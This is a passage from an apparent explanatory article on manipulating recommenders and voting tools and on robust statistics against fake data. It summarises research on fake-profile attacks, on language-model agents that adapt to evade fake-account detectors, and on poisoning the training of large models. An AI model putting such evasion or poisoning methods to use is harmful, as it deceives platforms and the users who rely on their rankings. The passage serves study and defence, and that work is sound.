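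Candidates and parties could use the other four methods on their own. A party could field more candidates or arrange its lists to its advantage, and a candidate could tailor answers to data about voters. An artificial candidate designed this way appeared in more than half of the top recommendations in almost every canton, and data from 1% of voters was nearly as useful as the full set. The easiest method was to choose "rather yes" instead of "yes" and "rather no" instead of "no", which raised visibility by up to 248%.

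That method works because Smartvote squares the differences between answers. Suppose a voter gives four answers at the ends of a scale from 0 to 100, and two candidates both agree with her on three questions and disagree on the fourth. The first candidate also answers at the ends of the scale, so the differences are 0, 0, 0 and 100. The second always picks the milder option, so the differences are 25, 25, 25 and 75. Smartvote adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives distances of 100 for the first candidate and about 87 for the second. The second ranks higher even though both take the same side on every question. If Smartvote added the differences without squaring them, the totals would be 100 and 150, and the first would rank higher.

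Real voters also give mild answers, so adding the differences does not remove the advantage entirely. On average, a party that switched to moderate answers gained 207% in visibility under the squared formula and 46% under the simple sum. It lost 27% under a third formula, which compares the angle between two sets of answers. Accuracy hardly changed. The list that Smartvote ranked first belonged to the voter's preferred party 41.0% of the time under the squared formula, 41.8% under the simple sum and 40.2% under the angle formula. Politools was considering both alternatives when the study came out. It is impossible to tell from the data whether anyone has exploited the squared formula, because a candidate doing so would give the same answers as a sincere moderate.

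### Methods that limit the damage

Some recommendation methods are much easier to manipulate than others. A nearest-neighbour method predicts Ana's rating of a film by averaging the ratings given to it by, say, the 20 users whose past ratings are most like hers. If an attacker creates 20 profiles that copy her ratings exactly, these profiles take all 20 places, whether the platform has a thousand honest users or a hundred million.

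Van Roy and Yan, in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* (2010), showed that methods they call linear are less fragile. When a linear method learns from a mixture of honest and fake profiles, its forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts it would make from each group alone. The weight on the fake profiles starts out equal to their share of the data. It falls for a given user each time that user gives a rating that the forecast from fake profiles predicted less accurately than the forecast from honest ones. If *r* is the share of fake data, the distortion over *n* of a typical user's ratings averages at most ln(1/(1 − *r*))/*n*, on a standard scale for comparing forecasts. With 10% fake data, this limit is 0.105 for one rating and 0.005 for 20. But the limit applies to the average, so an attacker who cares about only one product can concentrate the whole distortion on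 it.

Matrix factorisation can also be made less sensitive to false ratings. The ordinary version minimises squared errors, so a rating three stars away from the prediction pulls three times as hard as a rating one star away. Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl's *Robust Collaborative Filtering* (2007) proposed a version that limits the pull of large errors. Suppose a film has 100 honest ratings of two stars and ten fake ratings of five. The value that minimises squared errors is 2.27. Capping each rating's pull at that of a one-star error gives 2.10, which removes almost two thirds of the attack's effect.

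This defence works only on ratings that are far from the model's prediction. Suppose a fake profile has rated dozens of romance novels highly, as a real fan would, and then gives five stars to the romance it was created to promote. If the model predicted four stars, the error is only one star and the rating keeps its full weight. Gu and colleagues designed their fake profiles to be plausible in this way.

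### How well detectors work

A detector looks for profiles that differ from those of ordinary users, for example because their ratings are too extreme or too similar to one another. Fang and colleagues built theirs by training a classifier on 800 real profiles and 800 fake ones from the attack it had to detect. This favoured the defence, because a real platform rarely has hundreds of labelled examples of the attack it is facing.

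The classifier worked well against small attacks, cutting the hit rate of 58 fake profiles on Yelp from 22.6% to 4.7%. But 115 profiles achieved 18.3% despite the classifier, so an attacker could make up for most of its effect by doubling the number of accounts. At the price the NATO centre recorded for TikTok accounts, another 57 would cost about €4, although accounts on a review site may cost more.

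How often fake profiles generated by language models are caught depends heavily on the detector. Gu and colleagues found that two detectors did worse against such profiles than against any of the simple attacks. But *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack by Gu's team against five other detectors, which caught between 75% and 91% of the fakes. Each profile was plausible alone, but the profiles were too similar to one another.

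Nguyen and colleagues then built an adaptive attack, in which a group of language-model agents monitored the recommender's responses and changed their behaviour when they seemed to be attracting suspicion. The same five detectors caught only 26% to 35% of these fakes. The attack was also stronger, putting unpopular films in 4.0% of users' top ten lists on one MovieLens dataset, compared with 1.3% for the earlier language-model attack.

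Detectors also flag real users, and the published scores make this problem look smaller than it would be in practice. For one of the five detectors, the scores on that MovieLens dataset are consistent with each other only if about half of the accounts in the test were fake. They imply that the detector caught 91% of the earlier attack's fakes and flagged about 5% of real users. At those rates, on a site with 10,000 accounts, 300 of them fake, it would flag about 270 fakes and 470 real users. Against the adaptive attack, it would flag about 90 fakes and 5,000 real users, so a platform could not rely on it to remove accounts.

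### A guarantee from voting

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to end the contest between attackers and detectors with *PORE*, a defence that works whatever ratings the fake accounts give. PORE trains many recommenders, each on the ratings of a small random group of users. Each recommender votes for the items it would show a particular user, and PORE recommends the items with the most votes. If there are few fake accounts, many groups contain none, and an attacker cannot affect the votes of the recommenders trained on those groups.

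This lets the researchers calculate a minimum quality for the recommendations. A certified precision of 0.3, for example, means that on average at least three of the ten recommendations are ones the user wants, no matter what a given number of fake accounts do. PORE lost little or no accuracy when there was no attack. On MovieLens-100k, a dataset of 943 users, 33.3% of its top ten recommendations matched films the user had rated in data held back for testing, compared with 33.1% for an ordinary recommender of the same type.

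PORE's guarantee covers only small attacks. With its standard settings for this dataset, each recommender learns from a group of 200 users and casts one vote per user. Three fake accounts put at least one fake in more than half of the groups that produce a given user's recommendations, and the proof must assume that the attacker controls every vote from those groups. To push a film out of the top ten, the attacker needs ten other items with more votes, so even a film that every clean group votes for is safe only while more than one group in eleven (9.1%) is clean. With ten fake accounts, 9.5% of the groups are clean. With 11, the share falls to 7.5%, and the theorem can't guarantee any recommendation.

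The standard settings therefore can't certify anything once fakes exceed about 1% of the users. On a larger MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users, the same reasoning gives a limit of 27 fake accounts, or 0.4%. These limits are best cases, because clean groups often disagree about what to recommend. Training each recommender on 50 users would raise the limit on the smaller dataset to about 45 fakes, but would likely make the recommenders less accurate. The accuracy comparison above used groups of 300, for which the limit is six.

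PORE also takes a lot of computation, since the main experiments trained 100,000 recommenders. Jia and colleagues point out that its limits partly reflect the very cautious assumption that each fake account can rate every item on the site. A platform that capped the number of ratings per account might prove a stronger guarantee.

A more basic restriction is that PORE protects only against untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general. If it guarantees that four of a user's ten recommendations will be good, an attacker's product could still be among the other six, for every user on the platform. Sellers usually want to promote one product and may not care about the quality of the other nine recommendations. Jia and colleagues left it to future work to guarantee a limit on how many people would see a promoted item.

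### From small datasets to live platforms

The percentages in these experiments do not translate directly to a large platform. On a site with 100 million users, 0.5% would be 500,000 accounts, which would cost about €36,000 at the NATO centre's TikTok price. But an attacker may need far fewer, because a new product with six honest ratings is as easy to outvote on a huge site as on a small one. It is less clear how many people would then see the product, because it would compete with far more items for a place in each user's top ten.

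The experiments leave out the defences of live platforms. Researchers add fake profiles directly to the training data, whereas a real attacker has to create accounts, get past identity checks and avoid removal until the recommender has learned from them. But most account checks would not stop sellers who pay real customers for reviews, as some Amazon sellers did.

The recommenders in the experiments are also simpler than those on large platforms. Most learn only from ratings or a record of who used what, while X's feed predicts fifteen kinds of action and filters the results afterwards. The review-reading recommenders resisted attacks, which suggests that extra information can help, but an attacker can also try to fake each additional signal. Hiding the algorithm gives limited protection, because attackers can learn from the recommendations their fake accounts receive. Nguyen and colleagues'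 agents learned this way, without access to the algorithm's internal workings.

The datasets also don't change in response to an attack. The hit rate counts how many people would see the target, but not whether they would click on it or what they would do next. Real buyers might leave bad reviews, as they did for many of the Amazon products, and push the product back down the rankings. Or the extra exposure could bring genuine clicks that keep it near the top after the fake accounts have gone. An experiment that trains the recommender only once before the attack and once after can't show which would happen.

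The ratings in these experiments come from real sites, including Amazon and Yelp, and researchers generally treat every account in the original data as genuine. Some of those accounts may already be fake, in which case a detector trained on the data would learn to classify their behaviour as normal.

The best test would be for a platform to add known fake profiles to a private copy of its data and retrain its real recommender on that copy. This would answer most of the questions about size and hidden algorithms without exposing users to the attack, but it would not show how users would react.

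## What robust statistics guarantees

Robust statistics provides proven limits on how far false data can move a result, but each limit holds only under exact assumptions about what the attacker can do.

### Two models of the attacker

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the classic description in the 1960s. In Huber's contamination model, every piece of data comes from the mixture

P = (1 − ε)X + εN

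Here X is the distribution of honest data, N is any distribution the attacker chooses, and ε is the share of data that is false. With ε = 0.1, each rating has a 90% chance of being honest. The attacker can add false data but cannot see, change or delete the honest data.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a stronger model, in which the attacker inspects all the honest data and then replaces up to a fraction ε of it with anything.

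Fake accounts on a review site fall between the two models. They only add ratings, but their owner can usually read the other ratings first. A seller who refunds customers in exchange for five stars is closer to the stronger model, because some of those customers would otherwise have left an honest two-star review.

In both models, ε is the share of false data in a single estimate, such as one film's score, not the share of fake accounts on the whole site.

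### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

Suppose nine people score a film 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, on a scale with no upper limit. The mean and the median are both 3. If a fake account then gives the film 1,000, the mean jumps to 102.7 and the median stays at 3.

The breakdown point measures this difference. It is the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must control to move the result as far as they like. It is 1/*n* for the mean of *n* scores, since one score is enough, and about one half for the median. With the nine scores above, an attacker would have to replace five to move the median that freely.

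If adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to an estimator's result, the estimator's breakdown point cannot be above about one half. For example, starting from ten honest scores near 3, raising the first five by 1,000 gives list A, and lowering the last five by 1,000 gives list B. Each list differs from the original in only half of its scores. Adding 1,000 to every score in list B gives list A, so the results for the two lists must be 1,000 apart, and at least one of them must be 500 or more away from the original result. The same argument works with any number in place of 1,000. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, 2026) extends the proof to very general kinds of data.

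On a five-star scale, however, nobody can enter 1,000, and the median isn't always safer than the mean. If four fake accounts each give the film five stars, the mean rises from 3 to 3.62, while the median rises from 3 to 4.

A fake five-star rating raises the mean in proportion to its distance from the other scores, and the rating scale keeps that distance small. The median moves one place along the sorted list of honest scores for every two fake votes, so the size of its shift depends on how far apart those scores are. Suppose 11 people give a divisive film one star and ten give it five. Two fake fives raise the mean from 2.90 to 3.09, but they raise the median from 1 to 5. The breakdown point does not capture this effect, because it only concerns shifts without limit. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues make the same criticism of the breakdown point.

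Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2009), in *Rating Aggregation in Collaborative Filtering Systems*, tested whether the median protects a recommender from attack. They used a nearest-neighbour method on MovieLens ratings from 943 users and added 144 fake profiles that carried out the average attack. When the system recommended only a few films, combining the neighbours' ratings with a median instead of a mean made it much harder to push a chosen film into the list. The median made no noticeable difference in an item-based recommender, which predicts a user's rating of a film from the same user's ratings of similar films, because one person's ratings contain few outliers to correct. Even where the median helped, it would fail against an attacker who supplied most of a user's 20 neighbours.

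### Trimming and clipping

The trimmed mean discards the *b* lowest and *b* highest scores and averages the rest. With *b* = 1, the trimmed mean of the ten scores that include 1,000 is 3.25. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) proves that if no more than *b* scores are false, any false score that remains lies between the lowest and highest honest scores. A false score above all the honest ones would be among the *b* highest, so the rule would discard it.

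The platform has to choose *b* without knowing how many scores are false. Extreme false scores remain if *b* is too small, while too large a *b* discards honest scores and makes the rule behave more like a median. Trimming four scores from each end protects the film from any four false scores in the sense just described, but with the four fake fives it gives 3.8, which is worse than the plain mean.

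A clipped mean keeps every score but moves the extreme ones inwards. The platform picks a centre μ and a radius Δ, raises any score below μ − Δ to μ − Δ, lowers any score above μ + Δ to μ + Δ, and takes the mean. With a centre of 3 and a radius of 2, the score of 1,000 becomes 5 and the mean is 3.2. Adding one vote to *n* others moves the result by less than 2Δ/*n*. A five-star form is already a kind of clipping, which is why the fake fives did not distort the mean much.

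Clipping needs a reliable centre. If the platform used the plain mean of the ten scores, 102.7, as the centre, clipping would raise all nine honest scores to 100.7.

### One voter, one unit of force

Many decisions involve several numbers at once. To extend the median to them, statisticians often use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the votes:

minimise Σ‖z − θₙ‖

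Here θₙ is voter *n*'s preferred point and ‖z − θₙ‖ is its distance from the candidate result *z*. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) describes the geometric median as a tug of war in which every voter pulls the result towards their own point with the same force. The result settles where the pulls cancel out. Under the mean, a voter's pull grows in proportion to distance, so somebody 1,000 units away pulls 1,000 times as hard as somebody one unit away.

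Because each voter pulls with equal force, no minority can drag the geometric median arbitrarily far from the honest votes. If it moved very far away, the honest voters would all pull it back in almost the same direction, and together they would outweigh the minority. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median, with the same breakdown point of about one half.

A simpler alternative, the coordinate-wise median, takes the median of each number separately, but it can produce results that nobody would accept. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three voters who are dividing a budget among three projects and who each want to spend everything on a different one. For each project, two of the three voters want to spend nothing, so the coordinate-wise median allocates nothing to any project. The geometric median allocates a third of the budget to each.

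The geometric median takes longer to compute, because a computer has to search for the balancing point step by step.

### When each vote contains thousands of numbers

A recommender may describe each user with dozens of numbers, and a large machine learning model has billions of parameters. Medians give much weaker protection with this many dimensions, because an attacker who can shift each of *d* coordinates by about ε can move the result a total distance of about ε√*d*, by Pythagoras' theorem.

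Suppose honest data consists of points with 10,000 coordinates, each varying independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest point then lies about 100 units from the centre, since √10,000 = 100. An attacker who controls 10% of the data places every false point at 1 on all 10,000 coordinates, which is also 100 units from the centre. None of the false points looks unusually distant. With plenty of data, the estimates end up this far from the true centre:

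| Estimator | Error |
|---|---|
| Mean | 10 |
| Geometric median | 11 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14 |

Both medians do slightly worse than the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane show that errors of this size, proportional to ε√*d*, are a general weakness of both. Another extension, the Tukey median, avoids the problem by using the data's projections in every direction, but it is generally impractical to compute in many dimensions.

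Filtering is a practical solution because an attacker can move the mean far only if many false points push in the same direction. If a share ε of the points moves the mean by δ, those points must lie about δ/ε from the centre in that direction, so they add roughly ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance there. A computer can quickly find the direction with the highest variance, even in data with 10,000 coordinates.

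The method repeats three steps:

1. Find the direction in which the data varies most.
2. If the variance there is close to what honest data would produce, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, remove some of the points that are most extreme in that direction, and start again.

In the example, the variance along the line from the centre to the false points is about 900, when it should be about 1. Along that line, the false points are 90 units from the overall mean, and nearly all the honest ones are within 15. The filter can remove all the false points, which reduces the error almost to zero.

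A more careful attacker could move the mean by only 0.1, which would raise the variance from 1 to about 1.1. The filter might miss this attack, but it doesn't need to catch one that does so little harm. This is an advantage over the detectors in the previous section, which have to classify each account as real or fake.

Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the filter's error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε) when the honest data has few extreme values, as in a bell curve. If the honest data only has limited variance, the error is at most a constant times √ε. Neither limit grows with the number of dimensions. Early versions of the method needed impractical amounts of data and computing time. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) greatly reduced the amount of data needed, and *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) describes a filter whose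 running time is almost proportional to the size of the dataset.

The bell-curve guarantee still requires a number of data points proportional to *d*/ε², which is about a million in the example. It also assumes that somebody knows how much honest data should vary. Real users have clusters of shared tastes, so a filter could mistake a large group of horror fans for coordinated accounts.

### Protecting a model while it trains

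Most machine learning models learn in many small steps. At each step, the computer calculates a gradient for each portion of the training data. The gradient shows how to change the model's numbers to fit that portion better. The computer then averages the gradients and adjusts the numbers accordingly. A false gradient can distort this average just as a false score distorts a mean.

Suppose a model learns only one number, the film's score, which is currently 3. The nine honest ratings imply changes of −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, which average zero, so the score stays at 3. A fake rating of 1,000 implies a change of 997 and raises the average change to 99.7. If the computer uses the median change instead, the score stays at 3.

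Researchers usually study this defence in distributed training, where many computers or phones each calculate gradients from their own data and send them to a server. They call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine". In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026), for example, the server sorts the values it receives for each model parameter and takes a trimmed mean or a median. The results also matter for a recommender that one company trains on its own machines, because a fake profile in the training data produces false gradients.

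Krum, one of the best-known rules for combining gradients, selects a gradient that has close neighbours. If up to *f* of the *n* gradients may be false, Krum scores each gradient by its average squared distance from the *n* − *f* nearest gradients, including itself, and uses only the gradient with the lowest score. MultiKrum averages the *m* gradients with the lowest scores, so it discards less information from honest gradients.

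MultiKrum succeeds on one of the film-rating examples and fails on the other. With the nine honest scores and one of 1,000, it can average the nine best-placed scores, which leaves out the 1,000 and gives 3. With four fake fives instead, it can again average nine of the 13 scores. But the fives are close together, so MultiKrum keeps all of them and discards four honest scores (a 1, two 2s and a 3). The result is 4.33, which is further from 3 than the mean or the median.

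Engineers preferred MultiKrum to Krum for years, although nobody had proved that it was robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied the first proof. They measure a rule by its robustness coefficient, κ*. This is the largest possible value, over all attacks and all honest data, of

(distance from the result to the honest average)² ÷ (average squared distance of honest gradients from their own average)

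The coefficient measures the damage relative to how much the honest gradients differ from one another. Even a rule with a κ* of 2 gives a result close to their average when they are nearly identical, but the same guarantee allows a large error when they differ widely.

For 100 gradients, ten of them false, the paper's formulas put κ* between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for the version of MultiKrum that averages 90 gradients. In the worst case, MultiKrum's result is therefore between 0.7 and 1.6 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest gradient is. The ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that MultiKrum is better in this example, although it has done better in several experiments. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median as open problems.

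Measuring errors this way makes coordinate-by-coordinate rules look better. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the coordinate-wise median was wrong by 14 units, but honest points typically lay 100 units from their centre, so the squared ratio is only about 0.02. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) shows that by this measure the coordinate-wise trimmed mean is within a constant factor of the best possible rule. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses a definition that doesn't square the distances, and its guarantee weakens in proportion to √*d* for the coordinate-wise median but not for the geometric median. Which rule looks best depends partly on whether errors are measured in absolute terms or relative to how much honest points disagree.

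All these guarantees apply to the gradients the server combines at one step. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that some rounds can be unsafe even when the overall share of false participants is safe. Proofs for Krum commonly require at least 2*f* + 3 participants to tolerate *f* false ones, so a round with ten can include at most three false participants. If 20% of a large pool is false and the server picks ten participants at random, about 12% of rounds will exceed that limit. The proof doesn't rule out damage in those rounds, though damage won't always occur.

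### Limiting what each voter can do

The guarantees so far hold only if the false share stays below some limit, so they don't protect an item whose only voter is a fake account. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a different guarantee, Lipschitz resilience. A voting rule has this property if removing any one voter changes each item's score by at most a fixed amount *L*, so *F* fake accounts can change a score by at most *F* × *L*, even if they are the only voters.

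The mean fails this test because one voter can move it anywhere. The median also fails, even with a huge number of voters. If 1,000 people score an item 0 and 1,000 score it 50, one more vote decides whether the median is 0 or 50.

Allouah and colleagues' solution is the quadratically regularised median. It is the value of *z* that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|

where θₙ is voter *n*'s score. Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the result back towards zero, the default score for an item nobody has rated. To find the minimum, set the slope of the formula to zero. The first term has a slope of *z*/*L*. Each voter contributes −1 if their score is above *z* and +1 if it is below. At a value that isn't itself one of the scores, the balance is therefore

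z = L × (voters above z − voters below z)

With *L* = 0.1, one voter who gives an unrated item a rating of 100 moves its score to 0.1, and ten such voters move it to 1. The plain median would be 100 in both cases. Ratings of 1,000 instead of 100 would produce the same scores, because a voter's influence does not depend on how far their rating is from the score.

The proof of resilience uses the same slopes. Removing one voter changes the slope by at most 1 at any point. The spring makes the slope rise by at least 1/*L* for every unit of *z*, so the point where the slope reaches zero can move by at most *L*.

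The rule also limits the influence of honest voters. If everybody thinks an item deserves a 2, ten honest voters bring its score only to 1, and it takes 20 to reach 2. The table compares the rules in several cases, all with *L* = 0.1.

| Honest votes | False votes | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 at 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| None | 10 at 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
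| 10 at 2 | None | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 at 2 | None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 at 2 | 10 at −100 | −32 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 at 2 | 10 at −100 | −23.5 | 2 | 2 |

The plain median is better when most voters are honest and agree with one another, as in the last four rows, but the regularised median is safer when there may be no honest voters at all. A smaller *L* gives more protection but keeps new items near the default score for longer, which puts honest creators with small audiences at a disadvantage.

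In Bayesian statistics, which combines evidence with a prior belief, the spring corresponds to the prior. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues show that the regularised median is the most probable true score if one starts with a bell-shaped belief centred on the default and treats the votes as noisy measurements that are sometimes far off. A small *L* corresponds to a confident prior, which takes a lot of evidence to change.

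Their own version divides a total weight of 1 among the voters, so *L* limits the effect of a given share of the votes instead of a given number. If a million people agree on a score far from the default, their combined pull is no stronger than one person's would be, and the result never reaches their score, however many more people join them. In Allouah and colleagues' version, each new voter pulls with a full unit of force, so a large enough group that agrees always gets its score, but so does an attacker who can create unlimited accounts.

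A median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so Allouah and colleagues also designed a resilient version of the mean. It is a clipped mean centred on a regularised median, with a radius of *L*/4 times the number of voters. When *L* = 0.1, one voter who gives an unrated item 100 moves its score to only 0.05. As more people vote, the clipping range widens until it includes every honest score. With the same *L*, if all the scores are between −2 and 2, the rule is guaranteed to return the exact mean once there are 160 voters.

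They used both tools in a complete voting method, Mehestan, which also corrects for some people scoring more generously than others. It compares pairs of voters on items both have scored, puts everyone on a common scale, and then takes a regularised median for each item. If voters agree about the items and differ only in how they use the scale, the method provably recovers their shared opinion once enough people have scored each item. The theorem can require many voters. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and *L* = 0.1, it requires more than 1,280 per item, although fewer may be enough in practice.

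In a simulation with 150 honest voters and 300 items, setting *L* to 0.1 reduced Mehestan's accuracy only slightly when nobody attacked. When malicious voters took part, it made Mehestan much more accurate than an unlimited version. The malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, so this was a mild test. The theorem gives stronger evidence because it covers attackers who choose their scores carefully. The video recommender Tournesol uses Lipschitz-resilient rules on its live site.

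### Voters who exaggerate

Genuine users can also distort a result. Someone who thinks a restaurant deserves four stars may give it five to raise an average of three. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can bring the result closer to their real opinion by misreporting it.

The mean is far from strategyproof. Among the nine scores for the film, the person who gave it a 5 could make the mean exactly 5 by reporting 23, while the median would stay at 3. A voter whose score is above the median already pulls it up as hard as possible, so reporting a higher score doesn't change it. The regularised median of a single item is strategyproof for the same reason. But when the number of voters is even, the common practice of taking the halfway point between the two middle scores is not strategyproof. If two people want 0 and 1, the result is 0.5, and the first person can change it to 0 by reporting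 −1.

The geometric median loses this protection when voters decide several numbers at once. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give a simple case with three voters in which lying reduces one voter's distance from the result by a factor of about 1.15. They then prove that for any factor, however large, some arrangement of votes lets one voter gain by that factor.

The large gains from exaggerating occur when opinion is polarised. If people disagree sharply about one question but hardly at all about another, the geometric median moves much more easily along the first question than along the second. Each voter pulls on the median with one unit of force, and can get more out of that force by exaggerating on the divisive question and putting less weight on the other. If many people do this, the reported votes become more polarised than real opinion, which increases the reward for exaggerating.

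El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee, which limits the factor by which a voter can gain by lying. It holds with high probability if there are many other voters and their votes come independently from a smooth distribution with at least five dimensions. The limit depends on how much harder the result is to move in some directions than in others. If it is equally hard to move in all directions, lying gains almost nothing. If it is four times as hard to move in one direction as in another, the paper's formulas put the limit between 1.25 and 4.

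Even these gains are less worrying than they sound, because they are ratios. One voter among a million can hardly move the result, so a voter can cut their distance from it by a large factor only if they are already very close to it. The theorem does not protect against coordinated accounts, because it assumes that the other votes are independent and covers only one liar.

A possible remedy is to reduce everyone's influence on the most divisive questions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that the right adjustment would remove the incentive to lie when there are many voters, but they don't know whether such an adjustment always exists or how to calculate it. The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof for individuals, but a group of voters can still gain by lying together, and it also left all three projects without a budget. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether honesty is the best strategy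 under Mehestan, which uses each person's scores to help set other people's scales.

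## What theory says robust statistics cannot do

Mathematicians have proved that even the best robust estimators have some unavoidable error. Some of these proofs apply to every possible estimator. Others apply only to particular methods, so a better method might have less error.

### When honest users disagree

Suppose ten users each report a number, and the platform knows that two of the reports are false but not which two. Eight users report −1 and two report +1. If the two +1 reports are false, the honest mean is −1. If two of the −1 reports are false, the honest reports are six of −1 and two of +1, with a mean of −0.5.

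The platform receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its estimator must return the same estimate. The two honest means are 0.5 apart, so that estimate is off by at least 0.25 in at least one case.

| Estimator | Answer | Error if both +1 reports are false | Error if two −1 reports are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Median | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best possible | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

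*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version of this proof. If *f* of *N* users are false and every report lies within a distance Δ of zero, then every estimator has an error of at least *f*Δ/(*N* − *f*) in at least one case. Recruiting more users doesn't lower this bound if the share of false users stays the same.

For a single score, the limit is often mild. On a five-star scale, Δ is 2, so the unavoidable error is half a star when 20% of the ratings are false and 0.02 stars when 1% are. The paper focuses more on large AI models. In its example, a model has a trillion parameters and one user in every thousand is malicious. No estimator can then guarantee a squared error below a million, which is a distance of 1,000 units. However, the example assumes that honest users' data can lie a million units from the centre,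 so the error is only 0.1% of that distance. The theorem doesn't show how much an error of that size would harm the model's behaviour.

A similar argument applies to classifiers, which sort items into categories such as spam and not spam. *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who gets to replace each training example with probability η. If two honest populations differ only in how they label one group of examples, and that group makes up no more than η/(1 − η) of the examples, the attacker can make the two populations' training data look the same. With η = 20%, the group could be up to a quarter of the examples. This holds even if a clear gap separates the two categories.

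The best counterargument is that honest users sometimes agree. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that secure training is possible when most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution. A platform can also ask questions that produce less disagreement, such as whether a video shows a gun rather than whether it is any good.

### Honest minorities can look like attackers

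In the example above, the two +1 reports could come from attackers or from an honest minority, and the median ignores them in both cases.

Suppose a platform asks 100 people whether a comment is hateful. The comment contains an Amharic insult that only the five Amharic speakers on the panel recognise. The median answer is "harmless". A trimmed mean that discards the five most extreme answers at each end discards the answers of all five people who understood the comment.

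The platform could ask only Amharic speakers, but a small panel is easier to take over. An attacker who wanted a harmless comment removed would need six fake accounts to outvote five Amharic speakers, compared with 101 to outvote the full panel.

Sometimes it is safer to discard nothing. In the table, the mean has a smaller worst-case error than the median because the false reports are no more extreme than honest ones could be. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for distributed training in which attackers can change only the labels on their data, for example by marking spam as "not spam". If honest participants' data differ enough, the plain mean's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, whatever share of the participants are attackers. The robust rules studied in the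 paper have weaker guarantees in this situation.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extended this to networks in which devices exchange models with their neighbours instead of using a central server. In one test, each of ten devices held images of a single handwritten digit, and one device had false labels. A weighted average stayed accurate on both network layouts tested, while five robust rules did much worse on one of them. No two devices held the same digit, so a rule that discounts unusual contributions risks discounting a whole digit. The layout matters because devices with false labels may make up a large share of a device's neighbours when it has only a few, even if they are only one in ten overall.

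These results depend on attackers being limited to false labels. An attacker who could send any number could shift a plain average by any amount with a single message.

### When a model has millions of parameters

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that some robust training methods can fail in large models even when all honest users agree. The proof covers linear and logistic regression trained by combining gradients with a geometric median or a clipped mean. Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an item by a learned weight and adding the results. Logistic regression does much the same to predict a yes or a no.

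In these models, each data point's gradient is parallel to its feature vector. If honest feature vectors point in random directions, then in a model with *D* parameters only about 1/√*D* of each honest gradient lies along the direction in which the model should move. The rest is perpendicular to that direction and mostly cancels out when the gradients are added. If *H* honest points each contribute a gradient of length 1, the proof shows that their sum has length at most about 13*H*/√*D*.

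The attacker picks any target model and creates *P* false data points that fit it perfectly. When the model being trained equals the target, these points have gradients of zero, so they act like *P* votes to stay there. The geometric median leaves a position that has *P* votes only if everyone else's combined pull is greater than *P*. The attack therefore works if *P* is at least 13*H*/√*D*, which is the same as

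D ≥ 169H²/P²

With 100 honest points for every false one, this gives about 1.7 million parameters. √*D* is then 1,300, so the honest points' combined pull is at most 1% of their number, and the false points can balance it. The clipped mean fails under the same condition, but there the false points must pull against the honest ones instead of staying neutral.

Three assumptions limit where this result applies. One is that honest users' features have no preferred direction, which is unlikely on a real platform. For example, most film viewers have seen the same few hits, so their feature vectors point in similar directions.

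The theorem also applies only to very large datasets, since *H* must be at least 6,272 × *D* × ln *D*. In this example, that means about 150 billion honest points and 1.5 billion false ones. Hoang gives a variant for smaller datasets, which requires *P* to be at least 728√(*H* ln *D*). If there is one false point for every 100 honest ones, the variant still requires about 76 billion honest points.

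Finally, the theorem proves that the target is a stationary point, meaning that training would stop if it got there, but not that training would get there. If the honest labels contain no noise, the true model is also a stationary point of the geometric median, because every honest gradient is zero there and most points are honest. A false point with ordinary-looking features pulls training towards the target about as weakly as an honest point pulls it towards the true model, and there are far fewer false points. Training that starts away from the target could therefore still end at the true model.

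An attacker who also chooses the features could do better by lining up all the false points in one direction, giving each about √*D* times as much useful force as an honest point. Hoang offers this as the intuition behind the theorem and suggests it may apply to neural networks and other robust rules, but neither extension has been proved.

### Would smaller models be safer?

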